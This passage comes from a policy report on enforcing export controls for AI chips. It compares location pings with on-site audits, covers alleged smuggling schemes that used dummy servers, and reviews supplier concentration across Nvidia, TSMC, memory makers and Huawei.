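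Other evidence supports Foster's account. According to the Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, developers have demonstrated delay-based checks on H100s, using the chips' existing ability to prove their identity. Transformer reports that Nvidia has said its chips can gather this kind of data. Fleet Intelligence is already widely installed, so distributing the software looks manageable.

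It is fairer to criticize the system as untested. A demonstration on a few chips whose owner wants it to succeed doesn't show how well the system would resist a smuggler, or how many false alarms a million chips would produce.

Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that real-time tracking is not feasible at scale because chips sit inside servers, often within complicated layers of infrastructure. A weekly check that the chip is not in China would be enough for the bill's purpose, and it is much easier than continuous tracking. The article's other argument, that a location means little without its context, is harder to answer. A chip in Singapore can pass every location check while a Chinese company rents it remotely. That case is left to the November 2026 rule on remote access.

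Foster plans to go further next year with a bill that would require a licence to operate advanced chips, verified before a chip could connect. This would be closer to the firmware licensing that Petrie proposed and would almost certainly revive the argument about kill switches.

### Inspectors and fake servers

Counting servers is easy, but an inspector can count only those the site's operator chooses to show. In the Malaysian case that CNAS describes, the front company showed inspectors its 2,400 chips and then shipped them out.

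US prosecutors alleged a more elaborate scheme in March 2026, when they unsealed an indictment of three people linked to the American server maker Super Micro, including one of its co-founders. They did not charge the company. Prosecutors allege that the three conspired to send servers with restricted Nvidia chips to China through a company in Southeast Asia, and that the scheme used dummy servers, with labels taken from the real ones, to deceive auditors.

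An indictment does not prove that the dummy servers existed or that the defendants are guilty. But chip smuggling in general is well established. CSET calls it indisputable that AI chips reach unauthorized countries, and Faisal reports that Nvidia's Jensen Huang acknowledged to senators on December 3 that smugglers take computers with Nvidia chips into China.

Even as an allegation, the case is a useful test for the bill. An audit that counted boxes and read serial numbers would have missed the fake servers that the indictment describes. An inspector could detect them by picking servers at random, switching them on and checking that the chips inside can produce signed reports, which a dummy can't. If a third of the servers were fakes, ten random checks would find at least one 98 percent of the time.

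The timing of visits matters as much. The bill asks for "periodic" audits, and Rehman objects that this permits visits on a known schedule, which give an owner time to prepare. If visits come on fixed dates every three months, a smuggler who ships the chips the day after one has three months before the next. In that time, 2,400 H100s working at 35 percent of peak speed could perform about 6.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly two thirds of the EU's threshold. Visits on random dates, averaging one every three months, would catch some smugglers within days, but about 14 percent would still go six months without a visit. Weekly pings would reveal a problem much sooner, but someone would have to act on it.

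### Controls that travel and controls that stay

The bill's options either track the chip or inspect the site. A location ping depends on a key in the chip, so it still works after the chip is moved. An audit, like cameras and guards, depends on access to a building, so it no longer covers the chip once the chip leaves.

| Event | Control that travels with the chip | Control tied to the site |
|---|---|---|
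| Resale | Still works, if someone updates the expected location | Ends, unless the new site also accepts inspections |
| Theft | Shows a missing or distant chip at the next check | Guards may prevent it, and an inspector may find the gap later |
| Repair | The chip falls silent, which looks like theft | The inspector needs repair records to explain an empty slot |
| Staff access | Staff can block replies but can't make a distant chip answer faster | Staff can prepare for visits, alter records or show fakes |
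| Offline site | No reply reaches an outside landmark | Works normally |

Tracking the chip works much better than inspecting the site when hardware is resold. A used server may pass through several brokers, and an inspector has no right to enter the next owner's building unless the sale or the export licence provides for it. Location pings don't require new access rights, but the chip's registered address has to be kept current. Otherwise, a legitimate sale from Johor to Jakarta would look like a diversion. A smuggler could also disguise a diversion as a legitimate sale by naming a false buyer.

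Repairs complicate both chip tracking and site inspection. Replacing a faulty chip also replaces its key, so the system has to retire the old identity and enroll the new one. A dishonest owner could report working chips as defective and send them abroad. An inspector could prevent this by collecting the chips reported as defective or watching their destruction. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes another approach, in which neighboring systems keep confirming that they are still together. Moving only some of the machines would raise an alarm, but moving a complete data center would not, unless at least one machine also responded to a landmark (a server at a known location).

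Pings do well on the practical criteria because owners could add them to H100s through software, a short weekly exchange takes almost no computing time, and an update could replace a faulty method. How well pings resist tampering depends on how hard it is to extract a chip's key. Audits also work on chips of any age and don't slow them down, but an owner can defeat them without laboratory work by bribing an inspector or preparing a warehouse for the visit.

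Some sites, such as military or high-security data centers, deliberately have no outside connection. The CAIS Action Fund presents on-site audits as the option that protects them. An inspector could also bring a small landmark into the building and connect it to the internal network. A chip that answered correctly within 1 millisecond would be within 100 km of the landmark, so it could not be in China unless the site was close to the border. A dummy server could not give the correct answer.

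## Who controls each layer: the suppliers of one AI rack

Every control, from a circuit on the chip to an audit of the building, needs a company to build or run it. So few companies supply AI hardware that a government might reach most of the world's AI computing by winning over a handful of them. The number of companies it needs depends on the layer, and the company with the largest market share often can't change what a chip does.

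### How a rack comes together

Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 is one of the most common systems for its AI chips. It holds 72 of them, each with about 2.5 times the computing power of an H100, so 89 racks would match the 16,000 chips in the example run. The Vera Rubin rack will replace it, but according to Epoch AI, Nvidia had only recently started shipping Rubin chips in October 2026. A GB300 rack takes shape in six steps:

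1. Nvidia designs the AI chips, the CPUs and the NVLink switches, and writes their firmware.
2. TSMC makes the dies. Epoch AI assumes that it finishes them about ten weeks before Nvidia sells the chips.
3. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacks of very fast memory that sit beside the die.
4. TSMC joins the dies and the memory into one package, using a process it calls CoWoS. This starts about eight weeks before the sale.
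5. Assemblers such as Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron mount the packages on trays, then fit the trays, switches and cooling into a rack.
6. A cloud company installs the rack and connects it to others. Nvidia also sells network cards and switches for this, though Amazon fits its own cards.

### Market shares at each step

By late 2025, Nvidia had sold about half of all AI chips but accounted for over 66 percent of the computing capacity in use, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Its average chip was therefore about twice as powerful as the average competing chip. Capacity is the better measure for rules that count FLOP. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* measures capacity in H100-equivalents, dividing a chip's advertised peak speed on 8-bit numbers by that of an H100.

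| Step | Main firms | Share, and what it measures | Firms needed to cover over half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia | Over 66% of AI computing capacity in use, late 2025 | 1 |
| Fabrication | TSMC | 85–95% of world capacity at 5 nanometers (nm) and below, 2024–2025 | 1 |
| Packaging | TSMC | Nearly all CoWoS capacity, 2025 | 1 |
| Memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Nearly all HBM; Micron had about a fifth by revenue in mid-2025 | 1 or 2 |
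| Board and server assembly | Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron and others | No comparable estimate | Probably several |
| Network cards and switches | Nvidia, and Amazon in its own racks | No comparable estimate | 1 for NVLink, probably more for cards |
| Data centers | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle | 71% of AI computing capacity owned, end of 2025 | At most 4 |

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* stops at the finished chip, so the figures for assembly and networking are the least certain. In the last row, five companies hold 71 percent, so the four largest must hold at least four fifths of that, or about 57 percent. The five companies' share of the total has risen from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI, so their share of new capacity is probably a little higher than 71 percent.

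Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all the firms' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and American competition authorities consider a market highly concentrated above 1,800. If TSMC has 90 percent of fabrication capacity at 5 nm and below, and one rival has the rest, the index is

90² + 10² = 8,100 + 100 = 8,200.

If TSMC had 90 percent of the market and ten rivals had 1 percent each, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index would be 8,110, with only 10 points coming from the rivals. Small suppliers therefore barely affect the index, although 10 percent of the world's output is more than enough for a forbidden training run. The index also depends on how the market is defined. Huawei makes its AI chips on processes in the 5 to 7 nm class, so some of the output most clearly outside TSMC's control is not counted in the market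 where TSMC has 90 percent.

### Power, access and interest

TSMC has the largest share of any firm in the chain but limited access to the chip. It makes chips from finished designs, doesn't write the firmware, and can't change a chip that has left the factory. Adding a circuit that the designer hadn't requested would be the kind of sabotage that governments fear during manufacture.

TSMC's main power is to refuse orders. A government could forbid it to package AI chips without an approved lock, and an inspector on its packaging lines could count nearly every high-end AI chip built outside China. But TSMC can be wrong about who its customer is. Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*.

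| Firm | What it can change | What it can't change | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Circuits, firmware and drivers, using its own signing keys | The software that customers write | Selling in as many countries as possible |
| TSMC | Which chips it makes, and for whom | Firmware, or any chip after delivery | Keeping its factories full |
| Memory makers | The memory stacks | The AI chip's firmware | Selling scarce memory at high prices |
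| Assemblers | Boards, plug-in modules and seals | Code that needs Nvidia's signature | Keeping orders that could go to a competitor |
| Cloud companies | Schedulers, customer checks and network cards | Nvidia's signed firmware | Renting out machines, and for some, replacing Nvidia's chips |

Nvidia has the most power over the chip and probably the most to lose. CSIS found that Nvidia, AMD and Intel worried less about the technical cost of built-in controls than about how buyers abroad would see them. That is plausible because designing a leading AI chip already costs more than $500 million, and a small extra circuit adds little.

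TSMC has less at stake, because if a customer leaves Nvidia for a Google chip, TSMC makes that chip too. An assembler could add a seal or a guarantee processor to the board, but customers who didn't want it could buy the same rack from another assembler. A requirement on assemblers would therefore have to apply to all of them at once, including small ones that are harder to watch.

Cloud companies have mixed interests. A licence check in Nvidia's firmware would burden their Nvidia machines, but it could make their own chips more attractive if the rule exempted them.

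### Chips designed by cloud companies

Google designs its AI chips, called TPUs, with the American chip company Broadcom. Amazon designs its Trainium chips through its subsidiary Annapurna Labs, with help from Marvell and Alchip. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) projects that custom chips like these will account for 27.8 percent of AI server shipments in 2026. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* (Josh You, 2026) estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026. Their combined capacity of 2 million H100-equivalents was twice the previous quarter's, and about as much as all of China had at the end of 2025.

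Controls in Nvidia's firmware don't reach these chips. Google would have to write its own controls and enforce the rule on itself in its own data centers, as Meta would with its scheduler. When Google sells TPUs to other companies, such as Anthropic, the enforcer is again partly separate from the chips' user. OpenAI is also turning to custom chips, as Google and Amazon did, and Broadcom has started shipping OpenAI's first one, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*.

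Custom chips still depend on TSMC, which makes them, and on the same three companies for HBM. A rule on the die would need the cooperation of Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD, which together use the large majority of the world's HBM and CoWoS capacity. Four companies are still few enough to negotiate with. If TSMC enforced the rule by refusing to package unlocked chips, only one company would have to enforce it, but the four would still have to design the locks.

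### Huawei

Huawei, China's biggest AI chip developer, has largely left this supply chain. Its Ascend chips made up roughly 6 percent of AI chips in 2025, and US export controls have pushed it to build them without TSMC. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) examined how much computing power these chips give China at one of its largest sites, in Inner Mongolia.

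Cottier and Bye did not need Huawei's cooperation to estimate the number of chips. They bought satellite images, identified the cooling equipment on each building and calculated how much heat it could remove, which gave them the power available for computers. They then assumed that Huawei had filled the buildings with the chips it was selling about four months earlier. They estimated 105,000 Ascend 910C and 8,000 Ascend 910B chips, or 81,000 H100-equivalents (90 percent confidence interval 36,000 to 141,000).

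That is about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee, which has the most AI computing of any site in the world. A training run that takes a month at Colossus 2 would take more than a year at Horinger, so the estimate is reassuring to a government that mainly wants to stay ahead, but much less so to one that wants to enforce a fixed threshold. If Horinger's chips reached the 35 percent utilization of the example run, they would perform 10²⁵ FLOP in about four days, or nine days at the bottom of the confidence interval.

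DeepSeek reportedly plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia (TechNode, *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia*, 2026). Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) lists a planned building with about 76,000 of these chips, which would add 37,000 H100-equivalents. At that rate, DeepSeek's cluster would have about 78,000 H100-equivalents, nearly as many as Horinger has today.

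Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought Nvidia chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000, or about a third of the country's AI computing. Those chips came from the usual suppliers, so a lock built into the silicon would have entered China with them, whereas Huawei's Ascend chips would have one only if Huawei added it.

Huawei might find it easier than Nvidia to add controls at several layers. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei’s Ascend and Kunpeng progress* describes Huawei as the closest thing China has to a vertically integrated supplier, making its own AI chips, CPUs and networking and controlling the software. It also owns the chips at Horinger. If China had signed a treaty requiring controls, Huawei's cooperation alone could cover most layers of the rack, but the company has no reason to cooperate with an American rule.

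### Whether the concentration is ending

Ansari argues that concentrated manufacturing makes hardware controls possible only for a limited time, and that developing and deploying them could take about that long. The evidence for this is strongest in chip design. According to the projection Tom's Hardware reports, shipments of custom chips will grow 44.6 percent in 2026, compared with 16.1 percent for chips sold on the open market, mostly Nvidia's. If both rates continued, custom chips would overtake the others in 2031, roughly when chips with new controls in the silicon could replace older ones at the frontier. By then, a lock that only Nvidia had adopted might cover less than half of new AI servers.

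Fabrication and memory look much more stable. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2026, and that the ratio will fall to 11 by 2028 as Chinese production grows. But Nvidia also gets more computing from each gigabyte of memory, and that advantage is set to grow from nearly 3 times to 9 times. Multiplying the two gives the gap in total computing output:

| Year | Gap in usable HBM | Gap in computing per gigabyte | Gap in computing output |
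|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 73 times | Nearly 3 times | About 200 times |
| 2028 | 11 times | 9 times | About 100 times |

So Huawei's output would still be about 1 percent of Nvidia's in 2028. If Huawei also smuggled in ten times as much HBM as China could supply, it would have eleven times the memory and reach about 11 percent of Nvidia's output. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) similarly argued that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would leave Huawei below half of Nvidia's output.

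Huawei's recent sales look better than these ratios suggest. One likely reason is that Chinese companies reportedly stockpiled foreign HBM before US export controls tightened, and Huawei allegedly got the 2 million chips from TSMC. Neither supply would be easy to obtain again. The forecasts could still be wrong, especially if Chinese memory makers improve faster than expected, but most AI computing will probably depend on TSMC and three memory companies for the rest of this decade. Ansari's warning applies better to China, the target of US export rules, because a separate supply chain is growing there.

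### Whether buyers would leave

CSIS warns that mandatory controls could end the concentration, because foreign buyers would look for suppliers that seem more neutral. It compares AI chips with the F-35, an American fighter jet. Spain, Portugal and Switzerland recently reconsidered or dropped purchases of the jet, partly because they worried about American control through its software. CSIS expects chipmakers in countries such as France, the Netherlands and Israel to benefit from a similar shift in chip purchases.

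Nvidia's losses in China are weak evidence for this argument because they mostly have other causes. The company has told investors that it is "effectively foreclosed" from China's data-center market, and analysts at Bernstein expect its share of AI chips there to fall from 66 percent in 2024 to about 8 percent. Tom's Hardware attributes the expected fall to US restrictions and China's push for domestic chips. For one Nvidia chip, the H200, the two governments' rules together prevent almost all sales. US rules let Chinese customers use it only inside China, while Beijing has told its technology companies to limit Nvidia hardware to their operations abroad.

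Many Chinese developers would rather have kept buying Western chips. Epoch AI expected them to keep preferring those chips for training when available, partly because the software for Chinese chips is unreliable and poorly documented. Buyers elsewhere would have the same software problems if they switched to Huawei. A French or Israeli design might have better software, but it would probably need TSMC and the same HBM, so a control at those steps would cover it too.

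The number of buyers who could leave is also limited. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that 72 percent of the AI computing capacity added since 2022 is in the United States, where an export mandate doesn't apply, and about 10 percent is in China. That leaves about 18 percent for all other countries. Losing those customers would still cost Nvidia billions of dollars, and they include the governments in Asia and the Middle East that CSIS considers most likely to want alternatives.

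For now, a shortage keeps many buyers from being choosy. In December 2025 a Micron executive said the gap between memory supply and demand was the largest in 25 years. TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity was due to grow from about 70,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to about 100,000 a year later, but that growth helps every designer that uses TSMC, including Nvidia's competitors. Once buyers can get enough chips from several designers, a control that only one designer has adopted will be much easier to avoid.
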